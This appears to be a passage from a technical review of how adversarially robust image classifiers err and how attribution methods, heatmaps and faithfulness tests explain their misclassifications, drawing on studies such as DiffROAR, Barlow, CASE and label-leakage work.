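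*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing robust networks of different architectures. On ImageNet, the networks' representations became more alike as robustness increased, but their predictions agreed less often. Two networks' representations were about as similar on images they classified differently as on images they classified the same way. This suggests that the disagreement comes from the final layer.

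Klabunde and colleagues then replaced the final layers of their most robust networks with new ones and trained only these layers on unaltered images. The networks agreed with each other more often after this change, so the original final layers had contributed to their differences. But the networks with new layers were less accurate and less robust than the originals.

Training new decision boundaries on the same features increased the number of errors, which suggests that poor boundaries were not the main cause. However, 30 epochs of simple training may not have found the best boundaries. The similarity measures also describe whole representations, so they could miss a small difference that decides between two close classes. The final layer helps explain why robust networks disagree, but how many of their errors it causes is still unknown.

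For a single misclassified image, there may be no definite answer to whether the weights or the activations were wrong, because the margin depends on their products and changing either could reverse the prediction. A user can only decide by comparing many images, for example to see whether a feature fails to respond to one unusual screwdriver or has too much weight for syringes in general.

### Do robust models make milder mistakes?

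The studies that measured the severity of errors found that robust models make more severe errors than standard models. If robust models rely more on features that related classes share, one would expect milder errors, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another instead of for a lorry.

In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100. They measured the severity of errors by the similarity between the predicted and true classes in WordNet, and by the share of errors in which both classes belonged to the same one of the dataset's 20 groups. The two measures gave almost identical trends. On unaltered images, the standard network made the mildest errors, and the adversarially trained network's errors were considerably more severe. Its errors were also more severe than the standard network's when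 strong attacks altered the images.

When images had the most severe natural damage, such as blur or changes in contrast, the robust network made the mildest errors for 6 of 19 kinds of damage, the standard network for 4, and a third network for the other 9. Abreu and colleagues had trained the third network first on images altered to resemble related classes and then on unaltered ones. The first stage didn't help without the second, so they suggested that features too fragile to survive an attack may still help a network keep related classes together.

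Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, used photographs of 1010 species arranged in a biological tree. Their measure, the average mistake, is how many levels one has to climb from the true species to reach a group that also contains the predicted one. A larger number means a worse error. For adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, both accuracy and severity got worse as the training budget increased:

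| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average mistake | Average mistake under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.4% | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 6/255 | 24.9% | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 8/255 | 19.7% | 3.76 | 3.71 |

The severity of the errors depended mainly on how the network was trained, since attacking the images hardly changed it. Jeanneret and colleagues taught the network broad groups first and species later, which lowered the average severity at the largest budget to 3.49. They didn't include a network without adversarial training, so their results show the effect of a larger budget but not of adversarial training itself.

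Both studies average severity over each network's own errors, and the more robust networks made more errors. Some of the additional errors may be on images that the other networks classified correctly, so the averages cover different images. Comparing severity on images that both networks misclassify would be a fairer test.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) found that adversarial training on individual classes failed to make models robust at the level of broader categories. This fits the earlier results but doesn't settle the matter, because the paper studied models that match pictures with text, and robustness at a broader level isn't the same as the severity of ordinary errors.

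These results are compatible with the grouping that Bai and colleagues found, which separates animals from vehicles in a ten-class dataset. A network can confuse a deer with a frog without mixing up those two groups. The same mistake counts as a bad one in the severity studies, which use finer groups.

Robust networks may also group images more by appearance than by meaning. When Seguin and colleagues searched for images with the most similar logits, a robust network's matches tended to have similar colours and shapes, even when they came from other classes. A standard network's matches were more varied but mostly of the same class. *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks* (2023) shows that visual and semantic similarity can conflict, and that training which reduced confusion between classes that only look alike also made errors under attack milder.

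This is another reason to choose the contrast class from the model's own scores rather than from WordNet. If a robust model mistakes a brown frog for a deer, another brown animal in the model's ranked list may best reveal the cause, even if a toad is the frog's closest relative in WordNet.

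## Explaining the errors of adversarially trained models

Adversarially trained networks usually make more errors to explain than standard ones. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022), a standard ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, while a robust one classified 56.3% correctly. Heatmaps are also more often worth making for the robust network's lower-ranked classes, because their logits tend to be closer to the top logit and related classes probably share more features.

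Adversarial training also makes many heatmaps look cleaner. The cleaner maps seem more accurate when they are built from pixel gradients. Adversarial training appears to make little difference for Grad-CAM and for methods that mask parts of the picture.

### Keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining

Gradient maps rest on the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. Shah and colleagues tested this with a procedure called DiffROAR. For every image, they ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then made two copies of the dataset, one with only the top k% of each image's pixels and one with only the bottom k%, and set all other pixels to zero. They trained a new network on each copy and compared the two networks' accuracy on test images masked in the same way:

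$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking gives a value of zero on average. A negative value means that pixels with small gradients are more useful for identifying the class than pixels with large gradients. Retraining is used because the original network was never trained on images with most of their pixels missing, so it might fail on them for that reason alone.

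Standard ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative DiffROAR whenever k was below 40%, meaning their gradient maps were worse than random at finding informative pixels. Robust ResNets had positive DiffROAR, which grew with the perturbation budget. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, small fully connected networks had positive DiffROAR with either standard or robust training, but the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher at k = 10%.

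These results concern the predicted class's own logit, but Shah and colleagues got the same results with gradients of the training loss. The loss gradient is the weighted contrast between the labeled class and all the others, up to a factor that doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels, so the advantage of robust networks probably extends to contrastive gradient maps. However, the test averages over whole datasets and doesn't separate out the misclassified images.

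It also measures how informative the pixels are for a new network, which may use them differently from the original. The shape of the mask could reveal the class, because robust gradients tend to follow the outlines of objects. A new network might recognise a horse from the pattern of remaining pixels, whatever their colours.

To avoid relying on a second network, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless pattern of lines. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. Both standard and robust networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradient maps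 marked both blocks, while the robust networks' maps marked only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, where the map for one image also marks places where the evidence lies in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' maps also marked only the digit. They proved that leakage can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the problem. In that setting, the gradient is equally large in every block that could contain the evidence and zero in the blocks that never do. If ordinary photographs produce the same effect, a standard network's gradient map for syringe could mark a patch of background just because syringes often appear there in other pictures.

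### Gradients and the nearest decision boundary

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) give a geometric explanation for the cleaner attribution maps of robust models. The smallest change that alters a network's prediction moves the image straight to the nearest decision boundary, along the boundary's normal vector. This direction shows which pixels have to change and in what proportion, and Wang and colleagues argue that a good attribution should recover it.

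In a linear two-class model, the gradient is normal to the decision boundary everywhere. A deep network with ReLU units is linear only within small regions, and its gradient can change abruptly from one region to the next. If the nearest decision boundary lies outside the region that contains the image, the gradient may correspond to a boundary that isn't actually there.

The problem shrinks when the gradient changes slowly. Suppose that, around an image $x$, moving a distance $d$ changes the gradient $g$ by at most $\lambda d$. If $x'$ is the closest point on the nearest boundary and $n$ is the normal vector there, then

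$$\lVert n - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Networks with stable predictions tend to have stable gradients, so $\lambda$ should be smaller in a robust network. Wang and colleagues checked this on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Finding the closest point on a boundary is computationally infeasible, so they used adversarial attacks to find a nearby one. They then measured the distance between each attribution and its counterpart based on that point.

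| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| Robust, $\ell_2$ budget 3 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Robust, $\ell_\infty$ budget 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| Robust, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 |

The distances are much smaller for the robust networks, but Wang and colleagues computed the boundary gradient from the predicted class's logit alone. The boundary between classes $a$ and $b$ lies where $F_a = F_b$, so its normal vector is the gradient of the margin $F_a - F_b$. The logit and margin gradients are the same when there are two classes and a single score, but they can differ considerably with 1000 classes. The geometric argument is therefore a reason to prefer contrastive attribution to a map of one logit.

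Adversarial training improved localisation on only one of three measures. The share of the plain gradient's total attribution that fell inside the box around the object rose from 0.47 in the standard network to 0.60 in the network adversarially trained with the $\ell_2$ budget. The overlap between the box and the positively attributed pixels stayed at 0.33, and half of the pixels inside the box had positive values in both networks, as they would with random signs.

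Wang and colleagues also propose boundary-based integrated gradients, which start from the nearby point on the boundary instead of a black image. In the robust network, this raised the share of attribution inside the box from 0.65 with ordinary integrated gradients to 0.74. In the standard network, the share rose from 0.50 to 0.54. The method also avoids a known problem with black baselines, which give no attribution to the black pixels of a black dog.

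The boundary nearest to a misclassified picture may lead to another wrong class. An analyst who knows the true class could instead search for the closest image that the network classifies correctly and start from there. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, and they evaluated only photographs that the network classified correctly.

### Why the maps are sparse

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain why so many pixels in these maps have values near zero. The idea is easiest to see with a linear score, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. If an attack can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, it can lower the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which is $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient.

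A classifier with a weight of 1 on a single pixel and another with weights of 0.5 on four pixels have weight vectors of the same Euclidean length. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ lowers the first classifier's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.2. If both classify unaltered images equally well, adversarial training will favor the first, whose gradient is zero at three of the four pixels. An $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.1 lowers both scores by 0.1, so training against it favors neither classifier.

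Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the number of training images and the width of the network grow, and let the perturbation budget and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss on unaltered data, training then selects one that minimises

$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

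The integral is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient over the data, $[f]$ measures how large the weights must be to compute $f$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and its training objective exactly matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain loss functions.

Experiments suggest that the effect carries over to ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, where larger budgets gave gradients with smaller $\ell_1$ norms and more values near zero. Even small budgets that barely affected accuracy made the gradients sparser. Counting values below a fixed threshold could be misleading, because the count also rises when gradients are smaller overall, but a measure of sparsity that ignores overall size showed the same trend. On that measure, $\ell_2$ training did not make the gradients sparser.

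The smaller gradients complicate the comparison by Wang and colleagues, because two short vectors are closer together than two long ones separated by the same angle. This may explain some of the large drop in the distances they report.

Clean maps are also not quite the same as sparse maps. Wang and colleagues found that the network trained with $\ell_2$ attacks had the gradients closest to the boundary, but this kind of training doesn't seem to produce sparsity. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) reports a similar division from earlier work, in which attributions from $\ell_2$-trained networks were better at emphasising important features and those from $\ell_\infty$-trained networks were better at identifying unimportant ones.

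Sparsity alone doesn't make a map more faithful. The penalty changes the classifier. A sparse map may therefore correctly describe a network that responds to fewer pixels, but it doesn't show what a standard network responded to in the same photograph.

### Nine attribution methods compared

Most comparisons of robust and standard networks use one or two kinds of gradient map. Nourelahi and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on standard and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. For each architecture, they used 2,000 images that both versions classified correctly. Each image had a single box around an object that filled at most half the picture.

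Two tests measured localisation. The pointing game checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies inside the correct box, and the other test checks whether a box drawn around the marked region overlaps the correct box by more than half. On both tests, robust networks did significantly better with the three gradient-based methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average effect over many combinations of present and missing pixels. There was no significant difference for Grad-CAM, the closely related CAM, or the four methods that mask or blur the picture, such as RISE.

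This agrees with DiffROAR and limits how far its result applies. Wang et al. and Lunk et al. discuss gradients with respect to pixels, and neither account implies that Grad-CAM, which works on a coarse grid of internal features, would improve. The two-stage contrastive maps of Xie et al. use Grad-CAM or RISE, so adversarial training may not make them clearer.

The results conflict more sharply on tests that track the class's probability. Robust networks did better with all groups of methods in deletion, where a small area under the probability curve is better. Standard networks always did better in insertion, where a large area is better, even though both tests scored the same maps.

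Nourelahi and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the networks' different confidence levels. On the images they used, the standard ResNet-50 gave its predictions an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. A curve that starts at 0.56 will usually enclose a smaller area than one that starts at 0.89, whatever the order of the pixels. The smaller area improves the robust network's deletion score but worsens its insertion score. Across individual images, the rank correlation between confidence and the deletion score was 0.78. In one example, a standard and a robust GoogLeNet produced nearly identical heatmaps for a pay phone, yet one network scored clearly better on deletion and the other on insertion.

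They therefore advise against using either test to compare networks that differ in confidence. The localisation tests remain, but they rely on the assumption that the evidence lies on the object. This assumption is reasonable for correct predictions but doubtful for errors, which the background may cause.

Cleaner gradient maps don't necessarily come with the robust network's lower accuracy. Nourelahi and colleagues also tested two ResNet-50 networks trained on both unaltered and attacked images, a method called AdvProp. These networks classified about 77% of ImageNet images correctly, slightly more than the standard network, and their localisation scores fell between those of the standard and robust networks.

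### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that compares robust and standard networks' attributions for the top-ranked classes on images they misclassify. Existing comparisons mostly explain one class per image, usually the correctly predicted one. Nourelahi and colleagues got similar results on 2,000 randomly chosen images, which must include many errors, but didn't analyse those errors separately.

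Separate maps for the predicted and true classes could be either harder or easier to tell apart in a robust network. Shared features should make the maps more alike. But subtracting one noisy gradient map from another may leave mostly noise, so a contrast between two similar classes could work better in a robust network, where the gradients are less noisy. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

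As with the severity of errors, a fair comparison would have to use images that both networks misclassify. Even then, the networks may predict different wrong classes and so require different contrasts. The test with image crops by Herdt and Otero Baguer included a robust ResNet-50, but it checked explanations of whole classes, not of individual errors.

### Attributes of attacked pictures

Studies of visual attributes come closer to explaining the errors of robust networks. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacked photograph of a painted bunting, a bird with a blue head and a red belly. The bird looks unchanged to a person, but the network classifies it as a herring gull. The attributes predicted from the network's features change with the class, from "blue head" and "red belly" to "white head" and "white belly".

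To predict attributes, they start from a table in which people have described each class by a list of attribute values, $\phi(y)$. They take the features $\theta(x)$ that a ResNet-152 computes for an image and train a matrix $W$ so that the correct class gets the highest value of

$$\theta(x)^{\top} W\, \phi(y)$$

The product $\theta(x)^{\top} W$ is then the image's list of predicted attributes, and the class with the nearest list is the attribute-based prediction. They used three datasets:

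| Dataset | Images | Classes | Attributes per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 | 50 | 85 |
| LAD, which covers many kinds of object | 78,017 | 230 | 359 |
| CUB, photographs of bird species | 11,788 | 200 | 312 |

For most attacked images that the standard network misclassified, the predicted attributes were closer to those of the wrong class than to those of the true one. This suggests that the attack changed the features and that the final layer wasn't the only source of the error. A higher score for "white belly" doesn't show that the network misclassified the belly as white, because the matrix learns to separate classes, and anything that makes the features more gull-like can raise that score along with those of the gull's other attributes.

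To check the attributes against the picture, Gulshad and colleagues ran a separate object detector that the attack hadn't targeted. It could locate attributes that the true and wrong classes shared, such as a long tail, but generally not those that belonged only to the wrong class. This could help tell an attack from an ordinary error, since if a network mistakes one bird for another because they look alike, a detector should find at least some of the wrong species' attributes in the picture.

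*Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) and *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (Gulshad, 2020) repeated the analysis with adversarially trained networks, using attacked images that the standard network misclassified and the robust one classified correctly. The attributes predicted from the robust network's features matched the true class again, from which Gulshad concludes that attributes "retain their discriminative power" in robust networks.

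The conclusion is weakest for the most similar classes. Under a weak attack, the attribute-based classifier lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on both the animals and the birds. Using the robust network's features restored 18 of those points for the animals but only 7 for the birds. Gulshad suggests that bird species share so many attributes that many values have to change before the classifier assigns an image to its correct class again.

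These later analyses explain the robust network's correct predictions rather than its errors. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* also examines attacked images that the robust network misclassified, and finds that their attributes were closer to the wrong class, as with the standard network. Adversarial training thus reduced the number of errors under attack without obviously changing the attribute pattern in those that remained. None of the three papers analyses errors on unaltered photographs.

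Gulshad also uses the attributes to choose a comparison picture from the wrong class. When an attacked photograph of a male mallard was classified as a red-breasted merganser, the method retrieved male mergansers, and for a female mallard it retrieved females. A random merganser could also differ from the mallard in sex, which would obscure the differences between the species.

### Patterns in groups of errors

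Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, use a robust network to explain a network's errors on groups of unaltered images instead of one image at a time. Their method, Barlow, takes its features from a robust ResNet-50, but the network under inspection can be a standard one. They chose robust features because people can recognise them more easily. Altering an image to strengthen one feature of a robust network tends to exaggerate something visible, such as a monkey's limbs and tail, whereas doing the same with a standard network mostly adds noise.

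An analyst first picks a class, such as "purse", and a way of grouping images. Grouping by label collects the images labeled "purse", which shows when the network misses purses. Grouping by prediction collects the images the network classifies as purses, which shows when it mistakes other things for purses. Barlow then selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the network was wrong, and trains a decision tree, at most three levels deep, to separate errors from correct predictions. Each branch is a rule such as "the buckle feature is below 0.36".

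Barlow ranks each branch by the product of its error rate and its error coverage, which is its share of all the errors in the group, so that a high-ranking rule has to describe a concentrated source of errors and account for many of them.

A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the ImageNet training images labeled "purse". The error rate was 41.8% for purse images with a weak buckle feature, which accounted for 64% of the errors. The error rate for the other purse images was therefore about 21%.

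Another of their examples is relevant to the screwdriver that GoogLeNet mistook for a syringe. The standard ResNet-50's syringe predictions were wrong 20.2% of the time overall, and 35.2% of the time when a feature that seems to represent the measurement marks on a syringe was weak. These weak-feature cases accounted for 49% of the wrong syringe predictions. Barlow's results suggest looking for a long thin object without measurement marks when a network wrongly predicts syringe, though Barlow can't explain why the network made that prediction for a particular photograph.

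Sometimes the presence of a feature raises the error rate instead. The network missed 65.9% of all images labeled "maillot", a swimsuit, but 75.6% of those with a strong water feature. Singla and colleagues call a feature like the water spurious because it has nothing to do with what the object is, and a feature like the buckle overemphasised because it belongs to the object but the network relies on it too heavily. A person has to judge which kind a given feature is.

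Barlow worked better for inspecting a robust network than a standard one. With trees one level deep and grouping by label, it found a rule that raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points and covered more than 20% of the errors for 97.7% of classes in the robust network, compared with 59.6% in the standard one. With grouping by prediction, the figures were 78.7% and 21.1%. Singla and colleagues point out that the features come from the robust network itself, so they naturally fit its errors better. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that robust networks make more understandable errors.

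For a standard network, Barlow's features describe the images, but the network may not use them. Images without a visible buckle could be hard for another reason, for example because they show the purse from behind. Singla and colleagues call the analysis correlational and leave causal tests to future work.

To test whether people could interpret the features, 312 online workers were shown 1,200 visualisations. Each combined the images that activated a feature most strongly, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it. On average, workers rated more than 800 of the visualisations above the midpoint of the scale for both ease of description and confidence. But workers didn't always agree on features that were easy to describe. Their descriptions of one feature in the "easy" group, related to scuba divers, included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and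 "monkey-like".

Singla and colleagues also gave 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft an hour each to inspect a robust ResNet-50 with Barlow. All of them could describe the features in at least one of the two groups of images they saw, and ten could describe them in both. One participant noticed that a feature relevant to seat belts looked like a hair detector. Participants most often proposed collecting more varied training images, but Singla and colleagues didn't test whether any of the proposed remedies would reduce the errors.

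Barlow records only whether a prediction was wrong, so it does not distinguish a purse mistaken for a backpack from one mistaken for a mailbag. Singla and colleagues suggest that users could also apply Barlow to pairs of classes that a network often confuses. For example, training the tree on images of screwdrivers and syringes might yield one set of rules for screwdrivers mistaken for syringes and another for syringes mistaken for screwdrivers.

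## Testing an explanation of a misclassified input

A strange heatmap can mean that the network relied on strange evidence or that the attribution method misrepresents the network, and a viewer usually can't tell which. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, that an explanation can look convincing without being faithful, or be faithful without looking convincing. The ambiguity is worse for a misclassified input, because people expect a network that made a mistake to have looked at the wrong thing, so almost any odd heatmap seems to confirm this. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, which needs only a second heatmap, and to leave studies with people until the end.

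### Does the heatmap change with the class?

*CASE* compares the heatmaps for the two highest-ranked classes of the same image. It takes the top 5% of pixels in each map and measures what share of them the maps have in common. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of these pixels by chance. A method passes on a given network if the median overlap is significantly below 50%, which is a lenient standard.

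The test covered Grad-CAM and four of its relatives on four networks, using ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly:

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| AblationCAM | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| LayerCAM | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Grad-CAM++ | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
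| ScoreCAM | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Half of the 20 combinations fail, and Grad-CAM, the most widely used of the five methods, passes only on DenseNet. The detailed results on the second dataset, CIFAR-100, are for DenseNet trained from five random starting points, and every method passes each time.

DenseNet's good results depend on which layer the maps come from. When *CASE* took them from the network's last normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer, all the methods in the table except ScoreCAM failed. *CASE* explains the difference by saying that the convolutional layer has fewer than 20 active channels per class and that these are selective. But this layer has only 32 channels by design, and the classifier also receives nearly 1,900 channels from earlier layers. Maps from the convolutional layer may differ between classes and still leave out most of the evidence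 behind the scores.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a method explains well. A method that marked random pixels would pass easily, and one that often produces blank maps might too, because the top 5% of a blank map is arbitrary. ScoreCAM passed on three networks, although *CASE* describes ScoreCAM's maps as often identical or absent.

The remedy in *CASE* is to remove the gradient direction shared with often-confused classes. If $g_u$ is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the last feature maps, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the three most confused classes, the method keeps

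$$g_u^{\perp} = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot \bar g}{\lVert \bar g \rVert^2}\, \bar g$$

and uses it in place of $g_u$ to weight the feature maps. This version passed on all four networks and with both DenseNet layers. Using one, five or ten confused classes instead of three made little difference. The subtraction could in principle leave almost nothing, if the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, but in none of 4,774 maps was the remainder shorter than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient.

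The method's maps overlap little partly because it removes what confusable classes share. The test also excluded misclassified images, so it is unknown how much the maps overlap when the runner-up is the true class.

### Unrelated classes as a control

If the maps for syringe and screwdriver overlap heavily, the network may be using the same long thin shape for both classes. In that case both maps are right, and the user needs a contrastive map. The attribution method may instead mark the same pixels whichever class the user picks, in which case the user needs a different method.

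Maps for a few unrelated classes, such as church or tabby cat, can help separate the two causes. If the church map also marks the shaft of the screwdriver, the method is probably insensitive to the class. If it looks different while the other two maps coincide, shared features are the likelier cause. Gu and colleagues ran this kind of control, comparing the maps for the top three classes with a map for ten randomly drawn ones, and their ordinary maps failed it.

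*CASE* states that most methods fail even for semantically distinct classes. Its statistical test doesn't quite establish this, because it always compares the top two classes, which are often related, and the paper doesn't report results for related and unrelated pairs separately.

A well-known illustration by Cynthia Rudin (2019) shows a photograph of a dog with two nearly identical heatmaps, one for Siberian husky and one for transverse flute. In *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023), Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues asked how general this similarity between heatmaps is. If heatmaps reflect what a network associates with each class, the husky map should look more like the map for another dog breed than the map for a flute.

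They tested this on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100. For every image, they compared the map for the true class with the map for each of the 100 classes, using four networks, three attribution methods and four measures of the distance between maps, for a total of 48 million comparisons. They then sorted the results by how far apart the two classes are in the dataset's hierarchy.

With ordinary training, maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient differed somewhat more for unrelated classes than for related ones. Perotti and colleagues think this is because related classes tend to look alike. The plain gradient showed no such pattern on any of the four networks, possibly because its maps usually show absolute values. In the invented example of the wolf with a harness, fur adds 2.0 to the husky logit and subtracts 2.0 from the flute logit, so fur would look equally important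 in both maps if the signs were dropped. It is therefore worth checking whether a map keeps its signs before concluding that the method has failed the control.

Perotti and colleagues also trained networks with soft labels that give partial credit to related classes. When the credit was based on the class hierarchy, heatmap distances followed class distances much more clearly, and the error rate rose only from 22.5% to 22.7%. But most of the effect came from the broadest division in the hierarchy. The heatmaps differed only slightly more for moderately distant classes than for close ones.

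Another network in the comparison also learned from the hierarchy, through a special loss function, but its heatmaps differed about as much between related classes as between unrelated ones. A network can therefore learn which classes are similar without its heatmaps showing it.

### Does the rival gain when the evidence is removed?

If a region explains why the network predicted syringe rather than screwdriver, removing it should reduce syringe's lead. Deletion tests can check this, but they usually record only how fast the explained class's score falls. *CASE*, for example, removed the top 5% of pixels and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability.

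On ConvNeXt, the average drop was 0.205 for the maps with the shared direction removed and 0.192 for Grad-CAM, but the difference was not significant. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM did significantly better than the maps with the shared direction removed, with drops of 0.154 and 0.147 compared with 0.132. (The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as better on VGG, but the mean reported for it is lower, at 0.102.) *CASE* suggests that features unique to one class may matter less for the network's confidence than features that several classes share. This is plausible, and it means the usual deletion score can penalise a map for leaving out evidence that doesn't explain the error.

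For an error, it is better to measure the margin between the predicted class and the contrast class, along with both logits. The blurring test of Wang and Wang comes close to this, since it tracks how the top two classes divide their probability. If both logits fall and the margin stays the same, the region held evidence for both classes, and the explanation has failed no matter how much confidence drops. If the margin shrinks, the logits show whether the predicted class lost support or the contrast class gained it. The probability of the contrast class alone can't show this, because it also rises when a stronger class loses support.

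A random region of the same size should go through the same procedure, because removing a twentieth of a photograph will often change the scores a little, whichever pixels are removed.

### The replacement pixels

The most serious problem with deletion is that the deleted pixels must be replaced with others, and the scores may change because a grey patch is unlike the training images rather than because evidence is missing. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, varying only the replacement pixels, which included several kinds of noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods under deletion changed considerably depending on the replacement.

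They show that this happens even in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the score by $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value, so input times gradient gives the best ranking. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score on average in proportion to $w_i$ alone, so the plain gradient gives the best ranking. Neither method is more faithful to the model. They measure the effects of different changes to a pixel, and the choice of replacement determines which effect the test measures.

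Insertion, which starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still very unlike the training data. A map therefore scores well mostly by quickly making the picture look normal again. For deletion, 80% of the score came from the early steps, where the image still resembled a photograph.

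None of the tested replacements both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. Filling the hole with content generated to match its surroundings didn't solve the problem either. Most replacements also weren't neutral, since the network often still predicted some class with confidence when replacement pixels filled the whole image.

The replacement for a deleted region can bias a contrastive test. If the network scores a smooth grey patch slightly higher for screwdriver than for syringe, replacing any region with that patch will seem to favour screwdriver. An analyst can check for this by running the network on the replacement alone and recording the margin between the two classes, then repeating the deletion with a second replacement that has a different bias. The explanation must hold with both replacements to pass.

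Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each network, one whose activations just before the final layer are all zero. Each class's logit then equals its bias, $b_k$, so the image adds no evidence for one class over another. This improved the trade-off but did not remove it.

Even a clean result from an insertion or deletion test concerns only the network's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that these tests do not constrain the computation inside the network, which may produce the same score in a different way when the image is altered. Retraining on altered images, as DiffROAR does, gives a network that has been trained on such images, but the test then evaluates that new network instead of the original.

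### An explanation that leaks its label

Someone studying a misclassified input usually knows its true class and asks for a heatmap of that class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that this choice can distort the explanation, a problem they call label leakage. A heatmap made for a chosen class ranks evidence for that class high and evidence against it low, so the class looks more likely from the highest-ranked parts alone than from the whole input.

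One example is a model that predicts from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient will be readmitted. Suppose the model gives a 55% probability of readmission for a summary that includes the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation for readmission may keep "chest pain" but drop "denies", and the model may give a probability of 80% for the remaining text.

The same thing happens with the wolf that the invented network classified as a husky. An analyst who knows the label might ask for the two features that contribute most to the wolf logit, which are fur and ears. With only these, the network would have given the right answer:

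| Features kept | Probability of husky | Probability of wolf |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.831 | 0.168 |
| Fur and ears, the top two for wolf | 0.401 | 0.598 |
| Fur and harness | 0.829 | 0.167 |

The harness outweighed the network's evidence for wolf, the right answer. The explanation for wolf omits the harness, so the network appears to have had good evidence and inexplicably failed to use it.

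Jethani and colleagues prove that features selected with knowledge of the true label can predict the label better, on average, than the entire input does. Features selected from the input alone cannot do this, because no prediction computed from the input can on average beat the correct probabilities given all of it. The improvement must therefore come from the label used in the selection. Guo's search for a crop that produced the labeled class has the same weakness, because it also uses the label to choose the crop.

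Using the predicted class avoids leaking the true label, because the prediction depends only on the input. But the explanation can still exaggerate the predicted class for a particular input, which makes the network look more decisively wrong than it was when that input is misclassified.

### Keeping the whole distribution

The alternative that Jethani and colleagues propose is to look for features that preserve the probabilities of all the classes, instead of features that support one. They call such methods distribution-aware. The value of a subset of features $s$ is

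$$v(s) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x_s)\big)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ are the class probabilities given the whole input and $p(y \mid x_s)$ those given only the subset. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Their method SHAP-KL scores each feature by how much it raises $v$ on average when added to subsets of the others. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to estimate these scores in one step.

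In the wolf example, the best pair by this measure is fur and harness, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. The pair contains the main evidence on both sides but doesn't show which side each feature supports, so an analyst would still need the contributions to the margin.

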